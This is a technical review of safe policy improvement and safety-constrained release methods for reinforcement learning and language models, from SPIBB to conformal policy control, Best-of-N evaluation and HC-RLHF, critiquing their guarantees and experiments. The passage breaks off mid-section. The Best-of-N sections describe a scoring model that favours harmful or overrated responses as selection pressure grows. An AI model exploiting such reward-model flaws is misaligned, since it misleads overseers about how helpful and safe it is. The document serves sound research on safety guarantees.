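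*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) calculates the slack for a simulated boat that earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall and returns to the start if it goes over. The problem has 25 states and five actions, with γ = 0.95 and total rewards between 0 and 80. For a slack of 8, the paper reports a threshold of 1,832,114 observations of each action in each state. That figure corresponds to δ = 0.95. At the stated δ of 0.05, the paper's formula gives about 2.07 million.

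The threshold that performed best on this problem was 7. The same formula then gives a slack of about 4,350, more than fifty times the range of possible rewards. So SPIBB's good results in experiments come from the copying rule, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for policies learned with such a low threshold.

### Robust baseline regret

An earlier approach by Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow considers every model M that is plausible given the log, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case improvement:

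max over π of min over M of [ V(π, M) − V(π₀, M) ]

The quantity in brackets is the improvement over the baseline π₀, and its negative is the baseline regret. Both policies face the same conditions, as in a paired comparison.

Petrik and colleagues proved that finding this policy exactly is NP-hard, so large problems need approximations. Laroche and colleagues object that the proposed approximation assumes the baseline's transition probabilities have no error, and that its final safety test consistently failed in their experiments. They therefore left it out of their comparison, so they didn't show how its policies would have performed. SPIBB avoids the hard optimisation by finding the best policy in a single estimated model, among policies that differ from the baseline only where the log has enough data.

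### The soft variant and its faulty proof

With a threshold of 20, SPIBB treats an action seen 20 times as unknown and one seen 21 times as known. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces this cut-off with a budget in each state:

Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π₀(a|s)| ≤ ε

The error term e(s, a) is inversely proportional to the square root of the action's count, so changing the probability of a rare action uses more of the budget. In the example with three actions, moving probability from A to C uses about 1.75 times as much of the budget as moving the same amount from A to B.

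The original proof that this method is safe assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow too fast from one step to the next, meaning that the expected error term at the next step is less than 1/γ times the current one. Scholl and colleagues show that this assumption fails in very simple problems. If an action leads to one of n states with equal probability, each of those states gets about 1/n of the visits, so its error term is about √n times as large. With γ = 0.95, the error term can grow by a factor of at most about 1.05, but with just two successor states it grows by about 1.41.

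They also tested the assumption on randomly generated problems. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied it everywhere.

The corrected method also requires that, in every state, the new policy's actions have an average estimated value at least as high as the baseline's. These estimates must come from the total rewards observed in the log after each action. With probability 1 − δ, the loss is then at most ε · G_max/(1 − γ), where G_max is the largest possible absolute value of the total reward.

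Scholl and colleagues then used the boat problem to test how useful the valid guarantees are. They excluded SPIBB because of its enormous threshold, and compared two versions of the corrected soft method with DUIPI, an older method that subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation from each action's value. DUIPI's guarantee is only approximate, because the method ignores correlations between errors and assumes that the values are normally distributed. The baseline scored 29.5, a policy acting at random scored 20.7, and the best policy scored 43.1.

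| Method | Guaranteed score, 10,000 steps of data | Worst 1% of runs, 10,000 steps | Guaranteed score, 1,000,000 steps | Worst 1% of runs, 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft method, Hoeffding | 21.5 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| Soft method, Maurer–Pontil | 21.5 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 35.4 |
| DUIPI | 26.5 | 29.7 | 37.6 | 38.0 |

The bounds held in all 10,000 runs, but the soft method's bounds rule out little more than a policy as bad as random behaviour. They also rest on a theorem that requires the total rewards recorded for each action to be independent. The test probably violated this assumption, because the totals from nearby visits in one long log share many of the same rewards.

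When Scholl and colleagues tuned the methods for performance instead, the soft methods did best at δ = 1, where the guarantee holds with a probability of at least zero and so provides no assurance of safety. The best performer in the SPIBB family was a new soft variant that has no proof of safety. It limits how far a policy can move from the baseline but doesn't count decreases in an action's probability toward that limit.

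Methods that restrict departures from the baseline had better worst-case results than methods that penalise uncertain actions, especially with little data, but their average results were usually worse.

### Requiring no loss on each outcome

All these guarantees concern a single reward. *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, by Satija and colleagues, extends them to several outcomes. With probability above 1 − δ, the new policy must lose less than ζ on each outcome separately. The user gives each outcome a weight, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum among the policies that meet this requirement. A badly chosen weight can therefore make the policy less useful, but the limit on losses applies to every guardrail whatever the weights are.

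The paper presents two methods. The first, S-OPT, uses the soft budget and adds a constraint for each outcome k in each state s:

Σ_a π(a|s) · Adv_k(s, a) ≥ 0

Adv_k(s, a) is the advantage of action a in state s, meaning how much better it is for outcome k than the baseline's average in that state, according to the estimated model. In the three-action example, suppose B is better than A for the goal but worse for a guardrail. To move probability from A to B, S-OPT would also have to move some to an action with a better guardrail outcome. If that action is rare, the soft budget limits how much probability can move to it.

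These constraints are stricter than a requirement on the policy's overall value, because a loss in one state can't be offset by a gain in another. But they let S-OPT optimise each state separately with a standard linear program.

Satija and colleagues state that S-OPT can lose at most ε · V_max/(1 − γ) on any outcome. Adding outcomes barely increases the error terms. But the proof uses a theorem from the soft method that Scholl and colleagues later had to correct. The theorem applies Hoeffding's inequality to values from an estimated model, a step that Scholl and colleagues know of no way to justify. S-OPT has the same gap because it also takes its advantages from the estimated model.

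The second method, H-OPT, adapts high-confidence policy improvement to several outcomes. It learns a policy on one part of the data and mixes it with the baseline in ten proportions, from 0% to 90% baseline. It then returns the best mixture whose lower bounds, computed on the rest of the data, exceed the baseline's recorded average on every outcome. With d outcomes, each bound has an error level of δ/d.

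Dividing δ by the number of outcomes is unnecessary because a policy has to pass every test, but testing ten mixtures on the same data does require a correction. With two outcomes, each test uses δ/2, so the union bound over the ten mixtures limits the error rate only to 10 × δ/2 = 5δ. The real rate should be much lower because the mixtures are similar, but the paper's proof covers only one candidate.

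### The grid-world test

Satija and colleagues tested both methods on 100 random 10 × 10 grids in which about 30% of the cells were pits. The agent had to reach the opposite corner quickly, and the second outcome was the number of steps it spent in pits. The baselines ranged from nearly random to nearly optimal, and the logs contained between 10 and 2,000 runs. They counted a policy as a failure if it did worse than its baseline on either outcome.

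Maximising the weighted sum alone failed often, however large the log was. Adding the advantage constraints without the soft budget helped, but this version still failed often on small logs because its estimates were unreliable. S-OPT and H-OPT kept their failure rates below the chosen 10% at every log size. S-OPT failed more often when its budget was looser.

With a well-chosen budget, S-OPT improved on the baseline more than H-OPT did with the same data. However, Satija and colleagues chose the budget by measuring true performance on one of the grids, which an operator could do only with a realistic simulator. In a smaller test with increasing numbers of guardrails, S-OPT still improved more than H-OPT with up to 16 guardrails, but beyond that both methods mostly kept the baseline.

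### The sepsis records

Satija and colleagues also used the hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They grouped patients' conditions into 750 states, and doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) into 25 actions. The first outcome was +100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. The second was a penalty of 10 for each treatment that doctors had used fewer than ten times for patients in the same state. The table gives doubly robust estimates on held-out patients.

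| Policy | Survival score (higher is better), weight on survival only | Rare-treatment penalty (lower is better), weight on survival only | Survival score, equal weights | Rare-treatment penalty, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 64.78 | 13.58 | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Weighted sum alone | 97.68 | 27.64 | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| Advantage constraints only | 91.62 | 15.18 | 86.77 | 2.53 |
| S-OPT | 66.11 | 13.42 | 86.77 | 2.53 |
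| H-OPT | 65.95 | 13.37 | 86.37 | 2.58 |

With all the weight on survival, the unconstrained policy doubled the rare-treatment penalty. S-OPT and H-OPT didn't increase it, but their survival scores were only slightly better than the doctors'. With equal weights, every method improved both outcomes.

The survival score of 97.68 is hard to believe because it implies that nearly 99% of patients would survive, compared with 86% in the records. On average, the policy's preferred treatments made up only 3% of the recorded treatments in their states, so the estimate is based on very little evidence. Satija and colleagues warn that none of these policies is ready for use in intensive care.

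The experiment also doesn't test the statistical guarantee, because Satija and colleagues set δ = 1 for S-OPT, as Scholl and colleagues later did for the soft methods. With equal weights, S-OPT's results are identical to those with advantage constraints only, so the soft budget apparently had no effect.

In 722 of the 750 states, doctors most often gave no vasopressors. The unconstrained policy recommended them in 562 of those states, and more than half of those recommendations were for large doses. S-OPT with equal weights recommended them in 93. These counts are the most informative result because a doctor can see from them that the constraints prevented a drastic change in practice, without having to trust the survival estimates.

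### Shielding unsafe actions

SPIBB follows the baseline where data are scarce, so it repeats any harm the baseline does there. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a shield to remove risky actions from the baseline as well. They compute the shield, a list of allowed actions for each state, from the log before learning begins.

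The operator must say which states are unsafe and which are targets, and must know which transitions are possible. The method then works as follows:

1. Put an interval around each transition probability, so that all the intervals together contain the true values with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. For each action, compute the probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities within the intervals and the safest possible choices afterwards.
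3. Allow the action only if this probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the tolerated risk.
4. Remove the forbidden actions from the baseline, share their probability equally among the allowed ones, and run SPIBB from this shielded baseline.

This gives an absolute guarantee about individual actions, but not about the policy as a whole. Suppose θ = 0.2, and in some state the agent can either follow a perfectly safe route or take an action that has a 19% chance of disaster and otherwise returns it to the same state. The shield allows the risky action because an agent that took it once and then chose the safe route would succeed 81% of the time. But a policy that took it five times would have a 65% chance of disaster. Galesloot and colleagues say they ignore past risk to keep the computation manageable.

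The tests covered four simulated problems, with 1,000 runs on each. The largest was a simplified Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states. With small logs, shielded SPIBB generally had better average and worst-case results than ordinary SPIBB. In Pac-Man, shielded SPIBB's average over its worst 1% of runs was better than ordinary SPIBB's average at every log size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded SPIBB almost never produced a policy with a negative score, which indicated a risk of falling in.

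If no action in a state meets the threshold, no valid shield exists. The method still returns a policy, but it allows the action closest to the threshold and any others that are nearly as good, so the guarantee no longer holds.

This probably happened often with small logs. The random problems have 50 states, four actions and four possible next states for each action. In these problems, an action seen ten times has an interval of about ±0.70 around each transition probability, and narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 1,900 observations. So the improvement with little data probably came from ranking actions by their worst-case risk, not from the certified threshold.

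More data can also make the shielded baseline worse. As the intervals narrow, some actions that were previously excluded pass the fixed threshold. Galesloot and colleagues saw this decline on some of their problems.

### Certifying the training data

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) certify the data a policy learns from. Their method is for cases where nobody can write down a cost for every action, but people can say which of two short clips looks safer and whether a whole run exceeded its safety budget.

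The method trains a model on the comparisons and uses it to score each recorded run. It tests the top 15% of runs first, then larger shares up to the top 70%, using 200 randomly chosen runs labeled by whether each exceeded the budget. It stops at the first failure and trains a policy to imitate the runs in the largest share that passed. With probability at least 1 − δ, it doesn't certify a set in which more than a fraction α of the runs are unsafe.

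Haroon and Fleming mainly use α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1. About 30 of the 200 labelled runs will fall in the top 15%, and that share passes only if at most four of them are unsafe. Because the shares are tested in a fixed order, the tests need no correction for multiple testing. The method can certify a bad set only if it wrongly passes the first bad share it tests, which happens with probability at most δ.

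The method certified a training set for only four of 15 simulated robot tasks. For the other eleven, it chose a cautious share of the runs, labelled it uncertified, and trained a policy on it anyway. An operator who wanted the protection of a baseline would have to keep her current policy in those cases.

All four policies with certificates and eight of the 11 without stayed within their safety budgets on average. Policies that imitated all the recorded runs met the budget on only two tasks. The comparisons and labels came from the simulator's own cost function, so the experiments did not test the method with human judgements.

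A mostly safe training set doesn't guarantee a safe policy. In a swimming task, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, below the 25% limit, although the method hadn't certified the set. The policy trained on that set had an average cost of 59, against a budget of 20. In another comparison, Haroon and Fleming trained 20 policies only on runs within the budget, and three of the policies still exceeded it.

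A certificate is also less reliable on tasks where the method rarely issues one, because the 10% error level limits wrong certificates as a share of all draws of labels, including those where the method refuses to certify. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated draws, and every one of those certificates was wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore estimate how often the method would certify and divide the error level, δ, by that rate. If the method would certify half the time, up to 20% of its certificates could be wrong.

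They also ran the finished policies in the simulator and computed bounds on their average costs. On ten of the 15 tasks, the bound was within the budget in all five training runs. Such a bound is stronger evidence about a particular policy than a certificate for its training data, but computing it requires running the policy before anyone knows whether it is safe.

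## Limiting how far a policy may depart from the baseline

If a candidate is slightly too risky, an operator can deploy a policy between it and the baseline instead of rejecting it. This requires a family of policies that runs from the baseline to the candidate, and data to decide how close to the candidate the deployed policy can be. Thomas and colleagues searched one such family, made up of mixtures, in 2015. *Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster and colleagues, uses another, which limits how much more likely any response can become than it is under the baseline.

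### Capping the likelihood ratio

The method caps each response's likelihood ratio, the candidate's probability of it divided by the baseline's, at a number β:

π_β(a | x) = min( π(a | x), β · π₀(a | x) ) / ψ

Here π is the candidate, π₀ is the baseline, and ψ is the sum of the capped probabilities for that prompt, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. If β is below the smallest ratio, the cap applies to every response and the result is the baseline. If β is above the largest ratio, the cap never applies and the result is the candidate.

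Suppose an assistant can refuse a dangerous prompt, answer it, or redirect the user to professional help. Only answering does harm.

| Action | Baseline | Candidate | Ratio | Capped at β = 1 | Policy at β = 1 | Capped at β = 2 | Policy at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Answer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Redirect | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.29 |

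The capped probabilities add up to ψ, which is 0.5 at β = 1 and 0.7 at β = 2. Dividing them by ψ so that they sum to 1 can push the ratio of the new policy's probability to the baseline's back above β. At β = 1, for example, the new policy answers 40% of the time, twice as often as the baseline. The ratio can be at most β/ψ, which is 2 at β = 1 and about 2.9 at β = 2.

The operator can deploy the capped policy without training a new model by using rejection sampling. The system samples a response from the candidate and accepts it with probability β divided by the response's ratio, or always if the ratio is below β. If it rejects the response, it samples again. At β = 1, the system accepts every refusal, two-thirds of the answers and a fifth of the redirections. It accepts half of all samples, so each reply takes two samples on average. If the operator later chooses a different tolerance for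 harm, she only has to change β.

This requires the probability of each complete response under both models, and Landesberg and Narayan found such probabilities unreliable when they came from a commercial interface. For long responses, the ratio of the two probabilities can also easily be in the thousands, so at a low β the system might reject thousands of proposals before accepting one.

### Choosing the cap from the baseline's data

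The operator chooses a tolerated level of risk α, meaning an average harmful rate, and must already know that the baseline's risk is no higher. For each β, she reweights the baseline's log to estimate the risk of the capped policy. She also adds one imaginary record, which stands for the next prompt and has the worst possible outcome. If harm is recorded as 0 or 1, the requirement is

( Σ w_i · h_i + w_max ) / ( Σ w_i + w_max ) ≤ α

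where h_i is the harm in record i, w_i is the record's importance weight under the capped policy, and w_max is the largest weight that the next response could have. The search starts at the smallest β and raises it until the requirement fails, then keeps the last value that passed.

Suppose the log contains 400 dangerous prompts, with 280 refusals, 80 answers and 40 redirections, and the operator tolerates harm on up to 35% of such prompts. The estimate is 34.4% at β = 0.7, which passes, but rises to 162/402, or 40.3%, at β = 1, which fails. The search stops at a β of about 0.72, and the resulting policy redirects users 17% of the time, compared with 10% in the log.

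### Why risk can rise and then fall

The full candidate in this example does harm on only 30% of dangerous prompts, so it would have met the 35% tolerance. But at any β between about 0.55 and 5, the capped policy is more dangerous than either the baseline or the candidate:

| β | Baseline | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate on dangerous prompts | 20% | 40% | 46% | 43% | 30% |

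As β rises from a low value, the policy refuses less often. Much of the probability taken from refusing goes to answering, because the cap still limits redirection, the action the candidate most favours. Redirection replaces answering only when β is high.

This breaks an assumption of conformal risk control, the technique that Prinster and colleagues extend. The original method tunes a setting, such as the number of labels a classifier reports, and assumes that moving the setting in one direction never increases the loss. It can then start with the most aggressive setting and stop at the first one that looks safe. When risk rises and falls, an aggressive setting may look safe by luck. Prinster and colleagues therefore search from the safe end and accept a β only if every smaller β also passes. In the example, the search stops before reaching the candidate.

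A plain mixture avoids the problem because its risk lies on a straight line between the two policies' risks. With a tolerance of 25%, an even mixture of the baseline and the candidate would redirect 30% of the time, while the capped policy with the same risk, at β = 0.4, would redirect only 12.5% of the time. But the cap limits the weights. If the baseline had redirected only one dangerous prompt in a thousand, the even mixture would give each of those records a weight of about 250, and a few of them would determine the mixture's estimated risk.

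Even the cautious search order doesn't guarantee that the risk stays below α. Prinster and colleagues prove this for the version of their method that tunes a loss instead of a policy. They construct three records and four settings such that, whichever record is the new case, a search that uses the other two records stops at the setting where the new case has its worst loss. The expected loss is then 1.5α.

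Their guarantee for policies therefore includes a second term:

expected harm ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε

Here ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration record is replaced by another. If α is 5% and ε is 0.01, the limit is 5.95%. The cap ensures that a small change in β changes any response's probability only slightly, but it doesn't ensure that ε is small. In the example, with a tolerance close to 46%, one record could determine whether the search stops near 1.5 or continues to the candidate.

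Other researchers have also replaced the assumption that risk moves in one direction. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, splits the original proof into two steps. The first shows that losses that move in one direction make the choice of setting stable, and the second shows that a stable choice controls risk. Any other source of stability can therefore replace the first step. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) show in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* that, with m possible settings and n calibration records, the risk exceeds α by an amount on the order of √(log m / n). For 20 settings and 4,000 records, this is about 0.027 before any constant factor, which is more than the assistant's 2% harmful rate in the earlier examples.

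In practice, the method also departs from the theorem for policies. When the log comes from several successive policies, computing the exact weights requires summing over every possible ordering of the data. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights by treating the records as independent draws from a mixture of those policies. They also estimate w_max from a sample of responses, and that sample could miss the largest weight.

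### What happened in the experiments

The experiment on medical questions tested the method for tuning a loss, so it did not involve a change of policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, and GPT-4o split them into separate claims. The system deleted every claim whose confidence score was below a threshold, and the loss was the fraction of the remaining claims that were false. A stricter threshold can increase the loss. For example, if an answer contains two true claims and a false one with the highest score, deleting the true claims one at a time raises the loss from 1/3 to 1/2 and then to 1.

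Over 25 random splits of the data, the new method held the average fraction of false claims at or below every target tested. It retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more. Part of one alternative's disadvantage comes from its high-probability guarantee, which is harder to meet.

The active-learning experiment did control a policy, an algorithm that chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft noise and healthcare use. The algorithm prioritized records with the most uncertain predictions, and Prinster and colleagues put many of those off limits with an artificial rule. With a tolerance of 20%, the method kept violations at the target while the prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without any control.

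In the biomolecular task, a language model with 14 million parameters was trained to improve sequences of 32 tokens. An artificial scoring function imitated the structure of a molecular design problem and marked some sequences as infeasible. After each round, the model was trained further on its scored sequences. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Controlled versions with tolerances above 60% performed slightly better than the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences.

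A fourth experiment added the method to a standard algorithm for finding the highest point of a two-dimensional function when some regions are forbidden. The standard algorithm alone exceeded the 40% tolerance at all three randomness settings. With the method added, it stayed below the tolerance and scored about as well or better.

These results are good evidence that the method can control risk in practice, but its performance gains may not carry over to an assistant. Avoiding infeasible sequences saves effort because they earn no reward, whereas a harmful answer may please the user who asked for it, in which case preventing it would lower measured helpfulness. The tolerances of 20% to more than 60% are also far above what an operator would accept for serious harm.

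### Average risk and the risk of one deployment

The guarantee concerns the average harm over all the datasets that the operator might have drawn. Most of the methods described so far promise something else, that the policy actually deployed meets the requirement with high probability. Suppose the limit is a harmful rate of 5%, and compare two invented procedures:

| | Usual result | Rare result | Average harmful rate | Chance of deploying a policy above 5% |
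|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | 2% harmful, for 90% of datasets | 30% harmful, for 10% of datasets | 4.8% | 10% |
| Procedure B | 5% harmful, for 96% of datasets | 100% harmful, for 4% of datasets | 8.8% | 4% |

Procedure A satisfies an expected-risk guarantee at 5%, but one in ten operators who use it deploys a policy with six times the permitted harm. Procedure B satisfies a high-probability guarantee at an error level of 5%, but its rare failures are so catastrophic that its average harm is well above the limit.

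Prinster and colleagues consider a guarantee that holds on average the natural one when deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population. That is convincing for an operator who recalibrates on fresh data every week, since her good and bad calibration samples will tend to average out. But an operator who calibrates once and serves millions of people with the result has only one sample, and if it is a bad one, it affects all her users.

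A practitioner can convert an expected-risk guarantee into a high-probability one, but only by setting a much stricter limit on the average risk. If the average risk is at most α, then by Markov's inequality the chance of deploying a policy with a risk above 5% is at most α/0.05. To keep that chance to at most 5%, she would have to set α at 0.25%, and the baseline's risk could be no higher than that. She would also have to allow for the extra term that depends on ε.

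### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to move away from a baseline. The baseline model writes N responses to a prompt, a scoring model rates them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. With N = 1 the policy is the baseline, and a larger N moves it further away.

A larger N always raises the expected score, but it can eventually make the responses worse, because the system increasingly selects responses that the scoring model overrates. The operator therefore has to estimate the true reward at each N. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, by Schweisthal and colleagues, estimates it from a log containing one baseline response per prompt and that response's true reward, such as whether an answer was correct.

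Their method doesn't need the probability of any response. Let r be the share of the baseline's responses to the same prompt that score lower than the logged one. If each individual response is rare, the importance weight is close to

N · r^(N − 1)

The logged response could be drawn in any of the N places, and it is selected only if the other N − 1 responses all score lower. With N = 4, a response of median rank has a weight of 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5, one that scores higher than 90% of the others has a weight of 2.9, and the best possible response has a weight of 4. The exact formula also allows for repeated responses, and the weight, which is the likelihood ratio, never exceeds N.

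To estimate r, the operator generates additional responses to each prompt and counts how many score lower than the logged one. She needs at least N − 1 additional responses per prompt, but can reuse them for every smaller N. Schweisthal and colleagues combine these weights with a model of the reward in a doubly robust estimator.

Their rule for choosing N works as follows:

1. For each N on a fixed list, estimate the improvement over N = 1 and its standard error.
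2. Multiply each record's deviation from the average improvement by a random number, using the same number for every N. Average the results, divide by the standard error, and note the largest value over the list.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, 2,000 in the experiments, and take the 95th percentile of the largest values as the critical value.
4. Subtract that many standard errors from each estimate to get lower bounds that hold for all N together.
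5. Choose the N with the highest lower bound if that bound is above zero. Otherwise keep N = 1.

Like the sup-t correction, the critical value accounts for the correlation between neighbouring values of N. This guarantees at most a 5% chance of choosing a policy worse than the baseline, but only in the limit of large samples.

### Results on maths problems

Schweisthal and colleagues tested the rule on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, with three small language models and two scoring models, OASST and Skywork. The log had 3,973 problems, and N could be any power of two from 1 to 256. They repeated the selection 100 times, drawing a different logged response for each problem, and measured the accuracy of the chosen policy on 1,319 separate problems. The table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points. The harm rate is the share of repetitions in which accuracy fell.

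| Scoring model and baseline model | Always N = 256 | Highest estimate | Harm rate | Highest lower bound | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Gemma-2-2B | +23.71 | +22.91 | 0% | +20.57 | 0% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | +15.92 | +15.07 | 0% | +14.12 | 0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3.5-4B | +3.11 | +2.91 | 0% | +2.23 | 0% |
| OASST, Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +4.51 | 0% | +3.98 | 0% |
| OASST, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | −0.09 | 53% | −0.05 | 12% |
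| OASST, Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | −0.82 | 73% | −0.19 | 14% |

Using lower bounds instead of choosing the highest estimate lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2.5 points when larger values of N helped. It prevented most of the bad choices when larger values could hurt, but the harm rates of 12% and 14% were more than twice the intended 5%.

The normal approximation is a likely cause. At N = 256, the 95% confidence intervals for a single N contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time, because so few records had a weight above zero. When the list was extended to N = 512, where only 0.5% of problems had a weight above zero, the two harm rates rose to 24% and 33%. The mistakes were also large. For Qwen with OASST, no N on the list was better than 1, so the average loss of 0.19 points must come from the 14% of repetitions with a loss. Those repetitions lost an average of about 1.4 points, nearly as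 much as always using N = 256 would lose.

When the same rule used importance weights alone, its harm rates were at most 1%. Its intervals at N = 256 were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as those of the version with the reward model, and it gained much less accuracy where larger values of N helped. With Skywork, it gained 8.86 points on Llama and 0.38 on Qwen, compared with 14.12 and 2.23 for the version with the reward model. Importance weights alone still seem the better choice for a guardrail, unless the operator limits the list to small values of N.

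Small values of N also make a strict bound possible. The estimated weights never exceed N and are right on average, so the Maurer–Pontil bound applies to them at every sample size. With 3,973 records and an error level of 5% for one fixed N, the bound's range term is about 0.9 percentage points at N = 4 but 55 points at N = 256.

### Adding a guardrail to Best-of-N

Schweisthal and colleagues certify a single outcome. If that outcome is helpfulness, their rule does not protect against a fall in harmlessness. Suppose a tenth of all prompts are dangerous, the baseline responds harmfully to 20% of those, and the scoring model always gives the highest score to a harmful response when there is one. With N = 4, the chance that at least one of the four responses to a dangerous prompt is harmful is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The overall rate of harmful responses would rise from 2% to 5.9%, while the estimated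 helpfulness might improve at every step.

To add a guardrail, the operator also needs graders to mark each logged response for harmlessness. The weights stay the same because they depend only on the scores. She then computes simultaneous lower bounds on the change in harmlessness for all values of N and rules out any N whose bound is below minus the margin. From the rest, she can pick the N with the highest estimated helpfulness. With several guardrails, the critical value must come from the largest error over every combination of N and guardrail, because different values of N may break different guardrails.

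This would work only for small N. At N = 256, the log is equivalent to only about 25 equally weighted prompts, so a normal or bootstrap bound would often miss rare harms.

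## Training a language model that must pass a safety test

Best-of-N sampling and capped likelihood ratios change which of a model's responses reach the user without changing the model. Developers more often retrain the model and then have to decide whether to release the retrained model.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the response they prefer a higher score. The developers then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people judge separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. The helpfulness judgments are used to train a reward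 model, and the harmfulness judgments to train a cost model, whose score rises with harm. The language model then learns to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost at or below zero.

Safe RLHF enforces this limit only during training and does not bound the probability that the finished model exceeds the limit on new prompts.

### A pessimistic constraint and a final test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds such a bound. Its method, HC-RLHF, follows the same two-stage procedure as high-confidence policy improvement. It trains the model on one part of the prompts to maximise reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average cost at or below a threshold τ. The trained model then answers the held-out prompts, and the cost model scores its responses. The trained model passes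 if the upper confidence bound on its average cost, computed with Student's t, is at or below τ. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found". HC-RLHF needs no importance weights because the trained model itself answers the test prompts.

The training constraint is

C̄ + K · s ≤ τ, with K = ρ₁ · t/√B + ρ₂ · t/√n

where C̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the costs seen in training, B is the number of responses in a training batch, and n is the number of test prompts. The second term predicts the allowance that the final test will subtract, multiplied by ρ₂ = 2, the same doubling as in the Seldonian preprint. The first term, with ρ₁ = 4, covers the noise in small training batches.

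The first term is much larger than the second. In the experiments, four processors handled 32 responses each, δ was 0.1, and the test set had 4,000 prompts. If B is 128, K is about 0.50, and only 0.04 of that comes from the second term. The training constraint therefore requires an average cost half a standard deviation below the threshold, while the test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. A model that also met its training constraint on new prompts would pass the test by about 30 standard errors.

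The proof that HC-RLHF returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ uses the standard argument for held-out data. The guarantee is approximate because it relies on Student's t, but Chittepu and colleagues also offer a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality. The printed algorithm mistakenly compares the bound on the raw costs with zero, even when τ is not zero. At τ = −12, it would accept a model with an average cost of −1. The test must subtract τ from each cost before computing the bound.

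### What the experiments tested

The experiments trained three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. The cost model rated 97% to 99% of the HC-RLHF responses as safe. When the HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF responses were both safe, the reward model scored the HC-RLHF response higher in 70% of cases for Llama and 92% for Qwen2.5.

These scores come from the same reward and cost models that guided training. As a separate check, Chittepu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to compare responses on 100 new prompts. The table gives the results for Llama.

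| Comparison | HC-RLHF better | Tie | HC-RLHF worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, against Safe RLHF | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Harmlessness, against Safe RLHF | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Helpfulness, against the fine-tuned model | 87 | 2 | 11 |
| Harmlessness, against the fine-tuned model | 85 | 8 | 7 |

If each win counts as +1 and each loss as −1, HC-RLHF leads Safe RLHF on harmlessness by 0.17 on average, with a 95% lower bound of about 0.03, so it would only just pass a paired test at a margin of zero. It would pass easily against the fine-tuned model, which is the natural baseline because both methods started from it.

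In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues varied the threshold. They trained Llama models on 72,000 samples, reserved 4,000 for the safety test, and checked the results on a large held-out set. HC-RLHF produced a safe model at all five thresholds (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF did so only at the first three. Chittepu and colleagues ran each threshold only once, which they acknowledge is too few runs to estimate a failure rate.

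The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the safety test from that of the stricter training target. Safe RLHF was trained to meet the threshold itself, so a small amount of chance variation could put the model over it. The experiments don't include Safe RLHF with a lower target and the same final test, which would have the same guarantee because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the candidate was trained.

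To check the guarantee directly, the researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B 30 times at τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, each time on 1,000 samples drawn with replacement. No run returned an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%, just inside the guaranteed 10%. But the runs shared one pool of data, so they were less informative than 30 independent ones. Even with independent runs, supporting a 5% guarantee in the same way would have required 59 without a failure.

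A bigger problem is that every candidate passed. The results would have been the same without a safety test, so they are evidence only about the training. Checking the test would require giving it models whose average cost is slightly above the threshold and counting how many it accepts. The two unsafe Safe RLHF models from the threshold experiment could have served as a first check, but the paper doesn't report testing them.

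### Where the cost model puts zero

The guarantee covers the cost model's average score, measured against an absolute threshold. It is meaningful only if a cost of zero corresponds to some level of harm.

In HC-RLHF it doesn't. The cost model learns from comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people find response y more harmful than y′ at

σ( C(x, y) − C(x, y′) )

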